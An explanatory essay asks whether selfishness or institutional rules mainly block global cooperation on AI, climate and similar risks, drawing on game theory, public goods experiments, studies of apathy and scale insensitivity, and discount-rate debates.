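# Is human self-interest the main obstacle to global cooperation on AI and other catastrophic risks?

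## The claim that selfishness is to blame, and how to test it

Some dangers, such as climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence, are too large for one country or company to deal with alone. Reducing them takes cooperation, which usually requires many parties to accept a burden, or give up something profitable, for a benefit that everyone shares. Governments and companies have often cooperated too little, and a popular explanation is that people are too selfish. The best-known version comes from Gus Speth, an American environmentalist who ran the UN Development Programme and later Yale's environment school. He told a conference that "the top environmental problems are selfishness, greed, and apathy".

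The line went viral, and Green Matters' *To Fix The World, We Need to Fix Ourselves First* (2026) still carried it under the headline last June. Speth's own view is more complex. In *Journey to the Most Fundamental Thing* (2025), he says he first realised that American environmentalism was failing, and that 35 years after the first Earth Day the planet was in worse shape than in 1970. He began writing books about what had gone wrong, and came to believe that environmental and social problems are so hard to solve because they grow out of a "terribly flawed system of political economy". Only later did he decide that a change of values was the most fundamental thing, because without it good policy ideas "will languish". In an older interview, Earth Charter International's *Turning Conscience Into Action*, he also blamed corporate money in politics, a UN environment agency too small for its job,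 and badly designed treaties, and said that values and policy would "drive and reinforce each other". He also named the ozone agreement as one that some people think works well. That counts against the viral version, because the people who signed it were presumably about as selfish as those who signed the climate treaty.

Critics now make the same charge about AI. In *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026), Dave Rollo blames a few "tech elites" who gamble with humanity's future for trillions of dollars in returns, though he too says an economic system drives them. In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us* (2026), Jonathan Cook blames the super-rich and their "pursuit of power and profit" for the state of the planet and expects AI to speed up the damage. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that he denounced the "culture of power"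 behind the AI race and wanted developers to work for the common good rather than profit. He also asked for robust regulation.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a different explanation at the Vatican presentation of that encyclical. He said that every leading AI lab, including Anthropic, works inside "a set of incentives and constraints" that can conflict with doing the right thing. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered by AI labs alone* reports that he thinks even well-intentioned researchers remain subject to those forces. An AI executive has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, because it blames the company's situation rather than its people. The explanation could still be right, so the question needs a better test than who sounds sincere.

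### Whose motives, and which ones

The words in these accusations mean different things. Self-interest is acting for one's own benefit, whether or not it harms anyone else. Selfishness is giving little or no weight to what happens to others. A baker who sells bread for a living is self-interested, but would be selfish if they knowingly sold bread that makes people ill. Greed is pursuing more wealth or power than one needs, in a way that harms others. Apathy is failing to act on a danger because one does not care or think about it. Unlike the other three, it needn't involve putting oneself first. Someone can love their grandchildren more than anything and still hardly ever think about rising sea levels.

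It also matters whether the self-interest is that of a person, a company or a state. Reuters' *Anthropic's Olah says AI must be guided from outside Big Tech* (2026) reports that Olah listed commercial, geopolitical and personal pressures, which roughly match these three. One of them can be selfish when another is not. A company can chase revenue while most of its staff would give up some of their pay for a safer product. A minister who refuses an expensive climate treaty may gain nothing personally and may sincerely be trying to protect voters' jobs. People's devotion to their own country produces self-interest between countries. A ruler can also wreck the state's interests out of vanity or greed. We can therefore infer very little about whether people are selfish from the fact that their states act selfishly.

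### Waltz's three levels

Students of war have argued about this for centuries. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz noticed that writers on the same subject kept reaching contradictory conclusions, and he sorted them by where they put the main cause. *Man, the State and War* (Waltz, 1959) distinguishes three levels of explanation, called "images".

On the level of human nature, wars come from selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity, and the cure is to improve or enlighten people. Speth's viral sentence is an explanation of this kind. On the level of the state, the trouble is who holds power in a country, how its economy works, and whether its citizens can restrain its rulers. Speth's complaint about corporate money in politics fits this level. On the level of the state system, the trouble is that no authority stands above the states to reliably make them keep their promises, so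 each has to look after itself. The United States and China could both want AI to develop more slowly, but no court could hold either to an agreement.

Waltz gives most weight to the state system, but as what he calls a permissive cause, meaning that wars happen because nothing prevents them. Wanting a million dollars does not by itself make a person rob a bank, he points out, but there would be more robberies if banks became easier to rob. The desire is the immediate cause, and weak law enforcement is the permissive cause that lets such desires have their effect.

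Because a permissive cause is always present, it can't explain why outcomes differ. States had no government above them when they agreed to protect the ozone layer or when they fell short on climate, so the lack of a world government can't explain why one effort went better than the other. Waltz concedes that his third level explains why wars recur but not why any particular war happens. The lack of a world government is also a poor explanation of how companies behave. Two AI companies in the same country have a government above them. If they race each other recklessly and no law stops them, the explanation has to come from the level of the state or from the people involved.

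### Public goods and the prisoner's dilemma

A stable climate is a public good, which means everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it. Enjoying it while leaving the cost to others is free-riding, and even people who badly want the good can be tempted to do it. For example, ten towns might share a dirty lake. A filter costs a town $10 million and produces $30 million worth of cleaner water, but all ten towns share the benefit equally, so the town that pays gets back only $3 million. It loses $7 million by building, whatever the others do. But if all ten build, each pays $10 million and receives $30 million. If each town considers only its own accounts, the lake stays dirty and every town is $20 million worse off than if all ten had built.

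In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) gives everyday examples of the problem. Each fisherman does better by catching more, but if they all do, the fish run out. Each commuter goes faster by car, but if everyone drives, they all go slower than if they had all taken the bus. Parfit also notes that few people are purely self-interested, but that this helps less than one would hope, because the same problem arises if everyone does what is best for their own family or the people they love.

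The version with two players is the prisoner's dilemma. The name, as Pettit, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, recounts, comes from a story about a district attorney and two prisoners whom she believes to be partners in a crime. In the usual telling she offers each a lighter sentence for confessing, and both confess, although both would have been better off if neither had. Put into points, with A's score first:

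| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. This happens even if both understand the table. Promising to cooperate doesn't help either, because each would do better by breaking the promise.

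People often apply the prisoner's dilemma to situations it doesn't fit. Parfit insists that in a true prisoner's dilemma, neither player's choice can influence the other's, now or later. Millions of drivers meet this condition, because no single driver changes what the rest do. But it often fails for a few nations or corporations that deal with one another year after year, since defecting today may bring retaliation and cooperating may bring cooperation. In those cases, it is unclear which choice is in a player's self-interest. Parfit discusses the nuclear arms race as an example, and thinks the dilemma may fit secret weapons research better than production or deployment, which the other side can see.

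### A game in which selfish players can cooperate

Now change one number. Suppose that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 points instead of 5, and leave everything else alone:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust game, or stag hunt. The second name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, which Waltz retells. Five hungry men agree to trap a stag, and a fifth of it would satisfy each of them. When a hare comes within reach of one man, he grabs it because it would satisfy him too, and the stag escapes. Rousseau's man may just be hungry and short-sighted, but Waltz points out that careful reasoning could lead him to do the same thing. If he lets the hare go, the man next to him might take it and leave him with nothing.

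The two players in the table can cooperate even if both are entirely selfish. If A expects B to cooperate, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so A cooperates. If A expects B to defect, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so A defects. A's choice therefore depends on how likely A thinks B is to cooperate. If A puts that probability at *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* on average and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should cooperate when *p* is above one half. Two selfish players who trust each other that much will both get 3 points and have no reason to cheat, while two who don't will both get 1.

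So an observer who sees two parties fail to cooperate can't tell from that alone whether they are in a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. Two AI companies that each say "we would slow down if the others did" might be truthfully describing a trust game, or they might be in a prisoner's dilemma and saying it to look cooperative.

### What "main obstacle" can mean

A lot of disagreement about selfishness comes from different meanings of "main". If boats are fishing a bay empty, the main obstacle could mean the factor behind most cases of overfishing. That is the owners' wish to earn more, which is behind practically every case. But owners in well-managed bays want money too, so if "main" means the factor whose removal would change the most, the main obstacle may be the lack of an enforced catch limit. If it means the factor that is easiest to change, the answer might be different again, such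 as the lack of a count of the remaining fish.

Speth calls value change the most fundamental thing, by which he seems to mean that it would make the most difference, since he thinks other reforms stall without it. Parfit's observation that "situations can be changed more easily than people" doesn't contradict this, because it is about ease. Waltz warns against analysts who seize on the most spectacular cause, or on the one they think they can do something about, and neglect others that matter as much. Greed is certainly spectacular, but how much would change without it is a separate matter, which can be tested.

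### Two tests

Parfit divides the solutions to these dilemmas into political ones, which change our situation, and psychological ones, in which we change. Each kind suggests a test. One is to ask whether the failure would go away if the parties cared more about others but the rules stayed the same. The other is to ask whether it would go away if the parties kept their original motives but faced different rules, meaning different payoffs, penalties, inspections and procedures.

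Both tests can be applied to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A values a point for B at some fraction *w* of a point for A, where 0 is complete selfishness and 1 is equal concern. When B cooperates, cooperating is now worth 3 + 3*w* to A and defecting is still worth 5, so A cooperates if *w* is above two thirds. At that level of concern, A also cooperates when B defects. The motive test therefore succeeds, but only if A values a stranger's gains at more than two thirds of A's own, which is a demanding condition. The rule test sets *w* back to 0 and fines every defector. Any fine above 2 points makes cooperation the better choice for complete egoists, whatever the other player does.

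So it makes little sense to ask what percentage of a failure is due to selfishness and what percentage to bad rules. In this game the failure needs both, so removing either one eliminates all of it. By that reckoning each factor is responsible for 100%, and the total is 200%. The total can also be zero. Let *w* be one third and the fine 1.5 points, and suppose B cooperates. With the extra concern alone, A compares 4 for cooperating with 5 for defecting, and defects. With the fine alone, A compares 3 with 3.5, and defects. With both, A compares 4 with 3.5, and cooperates. Neither reform alone sustains mutual cooperation, so a critic who saw them fail separately could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

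The trust game gives a different result. If A is certain that B will defect, no value of *w* below 1 makes cooperating worthwhile, so two players who care quite a lot about each other can still both defect. Concern does help somewhat, because with *w* at one half, A needs to see at least a one-in-six chance that B will cooperate, while a selfish A needs at least one in two. But the obstacle in this game is mostly what each player expects of the other, so inspections that let each see what the other is doing may work better than an appeal to conscience.

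Both tests are useful only if the imagined change is small enough that it might really happen. Waltz says that a world of perfect Christians would have no wars and that a world government strong enough to stop wars would stop them. He finds both statements true but trivial. It also matters who changes, because better motives on only one side can make things worse. In Waltz's example, from the 1930s, the Western democracies became more inclined to peace while Hitler became more belligerent.

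In practice the tests are also hard to separate, because somebody has to bring about the new rules. Parfit points out that a political solution is itself a public good. Everyone gains from the catch limit or the treaty, including those who did nothing to get it, so a purely selfish person in a large group will leave the campaigning to others. The problem may be small in a well-organised democracy, where people can vote for the rule. It is larger where no government exists, and largest where a ruling group opposes the change. Parfit thinks good rules may keep working among selfish people once they are in place, but may never be adopted unless some people are willing to do their share unprompted. This is the strongest form of Speth's case, and it depends on how many such people there are, which experiments on free-riding can help to estimate.

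## Free-riding: how selfish people are in experiments

Economists usually measure free-riding with the public goods game. Each of a few strangers receives some money and decides in private how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter then enlarges the pot and splits it equally among all of them, including any who put nothing in. Each player's payoff is

payoff = endowment − own contribution + *m* × total contributions

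where *m* is the amount every player gets back for each unit in the pot. It is below 1, so contributing always costs the contributor money. But *m* times the number of players is above 1, so the group as a whole gains.

In a much-copied version, which Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used, four players get 20 tokens each and *m* is 0.4. A token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so the group turns 1 token into 1.6 while the contributor ends up 0.6 down. If each player gives either everything or nothing, the main cases are:

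| | Payoff to you | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | 32 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 |
| Only you keep your tokens | 44 | 24 |
| Only you contribute | 8 | 28 |

This is a four-player prisoner's dilemma. Someone who cares only about their own payoff keeps all 20 tokens whatever the others do, but someone who values a token for another player more than half as much as a token for themselves would contribute all 20.

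### What people do with the money

Real players do neither. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West gathered the results of 237 such games with 17,940 participants. On average, people began by contributing 49% of their money, then contributed 2.4 percentage points less each round.

An average of about half could mean that everyone gives half, or that half the people give everything. To find out which, Fischbacher and colleagues asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how many tokens they would give for each average contribution by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20. A die then picked one person in each group whose table would count for real money, so everyone had a reason to fill it in carefully. The students played only once, so they couldn't gain anything by building a reputation. An entirely selfish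 player should have written 0 for all 21 amounts.

Thirteen of the 44 students gave nothing, however much the others gave. Twenty-two were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another six matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. But only four students matched the others exactly at every level, and conditional cooperators seldom gave more than the others did. Fischbacher and colleagues call this "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias".

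That experiment had only 44 students, but larger studies have found a similar pattern. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) repeated the experiment with 140 students and found that 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free-riders. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 people. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern, free-riding was frequent, and giving a substantial amount regardless of what others do was "very rare".

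That last result makes it less likely that a core of devoted people will do their share unprompted and get good rules adopted. Most people in these experiments will contribute, but they want others to contribute too, which is hard to guarantee. If 23% of people never give, a random group of four has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of ten has a 93% chance.

### Why contributions fall

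Fischbacher and Gächter found that giving declines only partly because generous people meet free-riders, feel exploited and stop. Besides filling in the table, their 140 students played ten rounds in groups that changed every time, and said in each round what they expected the others to give. After each round, each student moved their expectation part of the way towards what the others had just given.

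Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the game under different assumptions. When every simulated player gave exactly what they expected from the others, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens, where they started. When the players followed the tables the real students had filled in, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. Contributions therefore fell because most people wanted to give a bit less than everyone else, not simply because they had come to expect less of one another. Their expectations fell in response to the lower contributions.

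In these data, the average person gives about 1 token plus 0.425 times what the others give. If every player did this and expected the others to repeat what they last gave, giving that started at 8 tokens each would fall to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and end up below 2. The real decline was slower because people only partly revised their expectations.

Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions would fall even without free-riders, who "just" speed up the fall. The conclusion holds even though their average of 0.425 includes free-riders' zeros. Removing the 23% who never give raises the average only to about 0.55, and contributions still fall to just under 3 tokens. This doesn't rule out self-interest as a cause, though, because wanting to give a little less than others is a mild form of it.

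If these students were perfectly fair, under the same rules they would keep contributing 8 tokens each and earn 24.8 each, when they could have earned 32. This kind of fairness keeps a group at whatever level it starts from, even a low one. To reach 32, the students would have to be more generous than fairness requires or start out expecting more of one another.

### Are the contributors confused?

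All of this assumes that people understood the game. Fischbacher and Gächter thought this was safe to assume, because every student had to answer ten control questions correctly before playing. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, a behavioural scientist at the University of Lausanne, and several colleagues have argued that many players are confused anyway. In their view, most people want to earn as much as they can, don't see at first that contributing loses them money, and give less as they find out. If they are right, people are more selfish than the table of types suggests, and the decline in contributions only reflects how fast they learn.

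Some of the best evidence comes from games against computers, which players cannot help or treat fairly. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, 2016) compared these games with games against people. Players divided into the same types in both, and those who misunderstood the game gave more.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tested 616 participants in Lausanne. Before the main game, each played one round with three computers that chose at random. The researchers told them that no other participant would gain or lose by it. Even so, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of their money. In the first round with real people, the average was 47%. If we take this at face value, concern for other humans explains only about 6 of those 47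 percentage points.

Afterwards the researchers asked whether someone who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should base their contribution on what the others give. The correct answer is no, because giving nothing always earns the most. Only 25% got it right, and 53% said yes. Those people seem to have thought they were in something like a stag hunt, where even a selfish person does best by cooperating if the others do. A selfish person who makes that mistake will fill in Fischbacher's table just as a conditional cooperator would.

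In the main part of the experiment, different people saw different information between rounds. Disappointed cooperators should give less after seeing that others have given little, while confused egoists should give less after seeing their own earnings. Contributions fell by 3.6 points a round among people who saw only their earnings, and by 1.9 points among people who saw only what the others gave. The second decline did not differ significantly from the decline among people who saw nothing.

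Burton-Chellew and West's collection of 237 games provides a different kind of evidence. It is hard to learn that contributing loses money if your earnings mostly depend on what other people do. Take a player in a group of *N* who decides how to use one unit. Contributing it costs 1 − *m*, while the other players can bring in up to *m*(*N* − 1). The player's own choice therefore controls this share of the possible range of earnings:

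(1 − *m*) / [(1 − *m*) + *m*(*N* − 1)]

With *m* at 0.4, this share is one third in a group of four players but only 12% in a group of twelve. Contributions fell faster when the share was larger, as one would expect if people were learning from their own earnings.

However, altruism predicts the same direction. Each token does more good when the group is large or *m* is high, so someone who cares about others has more reason to keep giving. Burton-Chellew and West tested several models of altruism and found that they fitted worse, so their case depends on that comparison. They also had people put coins into a "black box" without knowing that other players were affecting the results. In groups of three with *m* at 0.4, where the player's share was 43%, contributions fell from 46% to 15%. When the share was 11% or 12%, contributions ended at just over half, and players apparently learned nothing.

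I think the strongest evidence against the types comes from ten games in the same paper in which *m* was above 1, so contributing everything was best for both the player and the group. People started by contributing 66% of their money. Altruists and egoists who understood the game would not have held back a third of it, though a spiteful person might have.

Defenders of the types have replied with their own experiments. Wang, Li and Wang (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required participants to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. Participants gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of types also differed between the two. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group,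 but this made no significant difference to what they gave. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, varied the payoffs and found that the most consistent conditional cooperators, about a quarter of participants, matched others only when doing so raised the group's total. Confused people would be unlikely to make that distinction.

The critics weren't persuaded. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the people in Wang's second experiment still failed Burton-Chellew's question after passing the quiz. They also cited an earlier experiment in which about 40% of 2,042 people got an easier question wrong. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang's team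 had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they couldn't show that better instructions had removed the confusion. Wang, Li and colleagues answered in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

Both sides are probably right about some of the players. The computer games make it hard to believe that half of all people are fair-minded cooperators who know exactly what they are doing, but the critics' own data don't show that nearly everyone is selfish either. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked people what had motivated them, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves and 6% chose making more than others. Another 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes, and 12% chose earning the most for the group, even at a cost to themselves. People may understate their selfishness in such answers. But while trying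 to earn money in a paid game is self-interested, someone can do it and still give some weight to others. A fair reading is that between a quarter and 60% of players act mainly for themselves, and even the lower figure is enough to put a free-rider in most groups.

### Not wanting to know

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) gives another reason, besides confusion, to doubt that fair behaviour comes from concern for others. In one version of its experiment, people chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, people still knew which option paid them $6 and which paid them $5, but not which was better for the stranger. Each option was equally likely to be the better one, and people could find out for free by clicking a button. Almost half didn't click. When the $6 option did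 leave the stranger with $1, only 38% of people chose the equal split.

If people wanted the stranger to do well, nearly all of them would have clicked to see the information. Many seem to want instead to avoid being knowingly unfair, which costs them less money. The result has held up across many later experiments. *Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues (2023), found that 40% of people avoided the information, and that altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common than when everyone received it.

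This supports the selfish reading of human nature, but it also shows that a small change of rules can get the same people to behave better. Here it was enough to show the stranger's payoff on the screen, without any fines. A company that suspects its product is harmful can also choose not to find out, and a law requiring it to study the harm and publish the results would remove that option.

### The same people with a power to punish

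A bigger change is to let players punish one another. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) added a second stage to the public goods game, in which players saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to reduce another player's earnings. This shouldn't make any difference to entirely selfish people who won't meet again. Punishing would cost them money and gain them nothing, so none of them would do it or fear it.

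People punished free-riders heavily, and more so the further they fell below the group's standard. In groups that stayed together, contributions rose to nearly the full 20 tokens. Without punishment, they fell towards zero. Fehr and Gächter's follow-up, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), never let any two of its 240 students meet more than once, so no one could profit later from punishing someone. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Contributions rose again, and 84% of the students punished someone at least once.

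The rule test gives a clear result here, since the same students, with the same motives, went from mostly free-riding to mostly contributing. But this rule works only because some people pay to enforce it. Punishing free-riders is itself a public good, and a selfish person would leave it to others, as Parfit said of campaigning for good laws. In the laboratory, enough people punish free-riders for the rule to work. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (Weber, Weisel and Gächter, 2018) found that even people who give nothing themselves will pay to punish others who give nothing. *Cooperation and Punishment*, an experiment that classified 628 people by how they contribute and how they punish, also found many free-riders of this kind, along with conditional cooperators who never punished. Willingness to enforce a rule is evidently a separate trait from willingness to follow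 it without enforcement.

Punishment also costs both the punisher and the punished money. In short games, these losses can cancel out the gains from higher contributions. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Over 50 rounds, groups that could punish earned more than those that could not, because the threat was eventually enough and people seldom had to carry it out.

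The effect isn't universal, however. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the experiment with students in 16 cities. In some, players often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This may have been revenge, or resentment of people who made them look bad. With punishment available, students in Boston contributed an average of 18 tokens out of 20, and students in Athens fewer than 6. In cities where players often punished contributors, allowing punishment did little or nothing to increase cooperation. Such punishment was more common where people disapproved less of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Sixteen groups of students are too few to establish cause and effect. But the rules were the same everywhere, so how well they worked must have depended on something the players brought with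 them.

### When a fine makes things worse

Rules can also change what people want. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals rose and eventually settled at almost twice the earlier level. When the centres dropped the fine after about three months, parents kept arriving late. Parents seem to have felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy, and the guilt apparently didn't return when the fine was removed.

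Samuel Bowles, an economist, reviewed a range of experiments on this problem in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (2008). He found that incentives can backfire when they make people think selfishness is the appropriate response, feel distrusted, or feel controlled. But he thought good rules give people a material reason to cooperate while also supporting their moral reasons.

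The earlier two-player prisoner's dilemma shows when this matters. In that game, neither valuing the other player's points at one third of one's own nor a fine of 1.5 points was enough to produce cooperation, but the two together were. Suppose the fine itself weakens the player's concern for the other. The player still cooperates if they value the other's points at more than one sixth of their own. Below that, they defect, and a reform that looked sufficient fails. A fine above 2 points would still work. The danger is therefore greatest with weak penalties, which are too small to control selfish people but large enough for decent people to feel that they can pay and stop worrying. The 10-shekel fine was probably one of these.

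### From students to states and companies

Students playing for $20 or $30 differ greatly from governments negotiating over climate or companies deciding when to release an AI model, and some of the differences make cooperation easier outside the laboratory. Experimenters remove reputation, friendship and future dealings to isolate motives. Governments and large companies know who their counterparts are and deal with them repeatedly over decades, which gives even selfish ones a reason to cooperate.

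Other differences from the experiments make cooperation harder. The people who decide for a state or a company are spending other people's money, and voters or shareholders may replace them for being generous with it. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003) also combined 130 comparisons, mostly from games like the prisoner's dilemma, and found that groups were considerably more competitive towards other groups than individuals were towards other individuals. We therefore can't assume that half of all governments are conditional cooperators just because half of all people are.

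The punishment experiments are the least applicable to states. The experimenter tells every player exactly what the others contributed and guarantees that a player can give up one token to take three from someone else. States often have to find out who is cheating, and the target of a sanction may be able to retaliate. *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) found that when players could retaliate against those who had punished them, people became less willing to punish and contributions fell. The standard game also assumes that each extra token does the same amount of good, whereas some dangers lead to disaster once they pass a threshold.

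The process behind the decline probably applies to governments better than the percentages do, because it depends only on how parties respond to one another. If every government aims to do slightly less than it expects from the others, and revises its expectations at each meeting, pledges will shrink even if no government set out to free-ride. More generous officials would slow this. A rule that ties each country's effort to what the others have verifiably done could stop it, but someone would have to check, and the countries doing the least would have to accept the rule.

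## Apathy: why distant and future harms move people so little

A free-rider notices a shared problem and chooses to leave it to others. Many people never make that choice because they haven't noticed the problem, and Speth counted their apathy among the world's top problems. But apathy covers several conditions, and only the first is selfishness. Some people don't care what happens to strangers, or to anyone born after they die. Others care, but feel much the same whether a disaster kills a thousand people or a million. Many more might care if they looked into the danger, but don't look because they can't see how their own effort would change anything.

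### Feeling the size of a harm

The economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much their household would pay for nets over waste-oil ponds, where migrating birds were dying. They told some people that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, they reported in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993). People were therefore willing to pay about 4 cents a bird to save 2,000 birds, but less than a twentieth of a cent a bird to save 200,000.

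This result calls for caution. Exxon funded the research while facing claims over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and it stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. The economist Michael Hanemann also noted in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation* (1994) that the questions described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Anyone thinking in percentages would have seen little difference. In 1997, the economist Richard Carson listed more than 30 surveys in which people did offer more for a larger benefit. But people seldom offer close to ten times as much for ten times the benefit, partly because household budgets are limited.

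People tend to value saving a given number of lives less when more lives are at risk. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this psychophysical numbing, and budgets can't explain it. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median answer was 100,000. People wanted about eleven times as many lives saved for the same money, apparently because they were judging the share of victims saved.

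A more famous finding has replicated less well. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007) that people gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 after reading about one hungry girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the study with about 1,000 people and found no difference, although the donations were hypothetical. People do respond too weakly to numbers, but it is doubtful that statistics make them less generous.

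More concern for others wouldn't fix this insensitivity to scale. If Desvousges's respondents had cared twice as much about birds, they might have offered $160 and $176, amounts that still barely reflect the number of birds. A rule can do better. For example, a government agency that values each life saved at about $10 million will count 200,000 deaths as a hundred times worse than 2,000, whatever its officials feel.

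### Why it can make sense not to look

The economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why sensible people know so little about politics, which economists call rational ignorance. Learning about a policy takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains next to nothing by being well informed.

Suppose a policy is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million citizens, and one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether they get it. Suppose also that an evening's reading makes a voter 10 percentage points more likely to choose the right side. For the voter's own benefit, the evening is worth

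$1,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 0.1,

or a thousandth of a cent. But the country as a whole gains $300 billion from the policy, so the same evening is worth $3,000 to everyone together. A voter who values a stranger's dollar at just one cent should value the evening at $30.

This makes political ignorance a kind of free-riding on better-informed voters, which a little altruism could overcome. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player had to value the other's gains at two thirds of their own before cooperating. Here, valuing other people's gains at one hundredth of one's own may be enough, because so many people benefit. In practice, hardly anyone does this calculation. People also can't tell which evenings are worth $30 until they have done some reading, and even a devoted altruist has a limited number of evenings to divide among AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and the climate.

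Changing the rules also works against apathy. Jurors pay attention to a long trial that none of them would have followed in the newspaper, because each of them has a real say in the result. Other rules make it unnecessary for people to learn the details. For example, most airline passengers rely on wing inspections without knowing how inspectors do them.

### How much a distant loss counts

Governments have a formal way to give distant harms less weight, called discounting. At a yearly discount rate *r*, damage that comes *t* years from now counts today as

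damage / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

A million dollars of damage in 100 years counts as about $370,000 today at an annual discount rate of 1%, $52,000 at 3% and $7,600 at 5%. At the 5% rate, preventing that damage isn't worth spending $10,000 today.

That looks like apathy written into a formula, but only part of it is. Economists often build the rate from three numbers:

*r* = *ρ* + *η* × *g*

Here *ρ* is pure impatience, which makes a benefit count for less merely because it comes later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If our descendants will be much richer than we are, a dollar will do less for them, so an egalitarian could discount their losses without caring less about them.

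The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 climate review for the British government used 0.1% for *ρ*, 1 for *η* and 1.3% for *g*, which gives a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his climate economics, preferred about 1.5%, 2 and 2% for the same three terms, which gives 5.5%. The million dollars of damage is worth about $249,000 today on Stern's figures and $4,700 on Nordhaus's, a 53-fold difference. Impatience accounts for a factor of about four, and different assumptions about growth and about how much extra money is worth to richer people account for the remaining factor of about 13.

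The argument from growth doesn't apply to extinction, because it depends on future people existing and being richer than people today. The case for discounting the harm of extinction therefore rests mostly on *ρ*. If *ρ* is 1.5% a year, a person living a century from now counts for less than a quarter as much as a person living today.

The discount rate is also a rule that officials can change. In 2023 the US government told its agencies to use 2% instead of the earlier 3% and 7%, and in 2025 a new administration reversed the decision. Moving from 3% to 2% raises the present value of our million-dollar loss from $52,000 to $138,000, even if people care no more about the future than they did before.

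### A game with the next generation

People in the future can't repay us or punish us, so the incentives that sustain cooperation in ordinary public goods games are missing. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) designed a game to study this in *Cooperating with the future*. Each "generation" of five players shares a pool of 100 units, and each player can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next generation. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another follows. A selfish player takes 20, because saving the pool only benefits strangers.

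In the first version, each player decided individually how much to take. A fair share was 10 units, and 68% of players took that or less, but in most groups a minority emptied the pool. Of the 18 games that reached a second generation, only four still had a full pool. Two had a full pool in the third generation, and none did in the fourth.

Hauser and colleagues then ran 20 new games in which each player voted by proposing an amount, and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived until the games ended. Voting still worked fairly well when the researchers made restraint more expensive or a next generation less likely.

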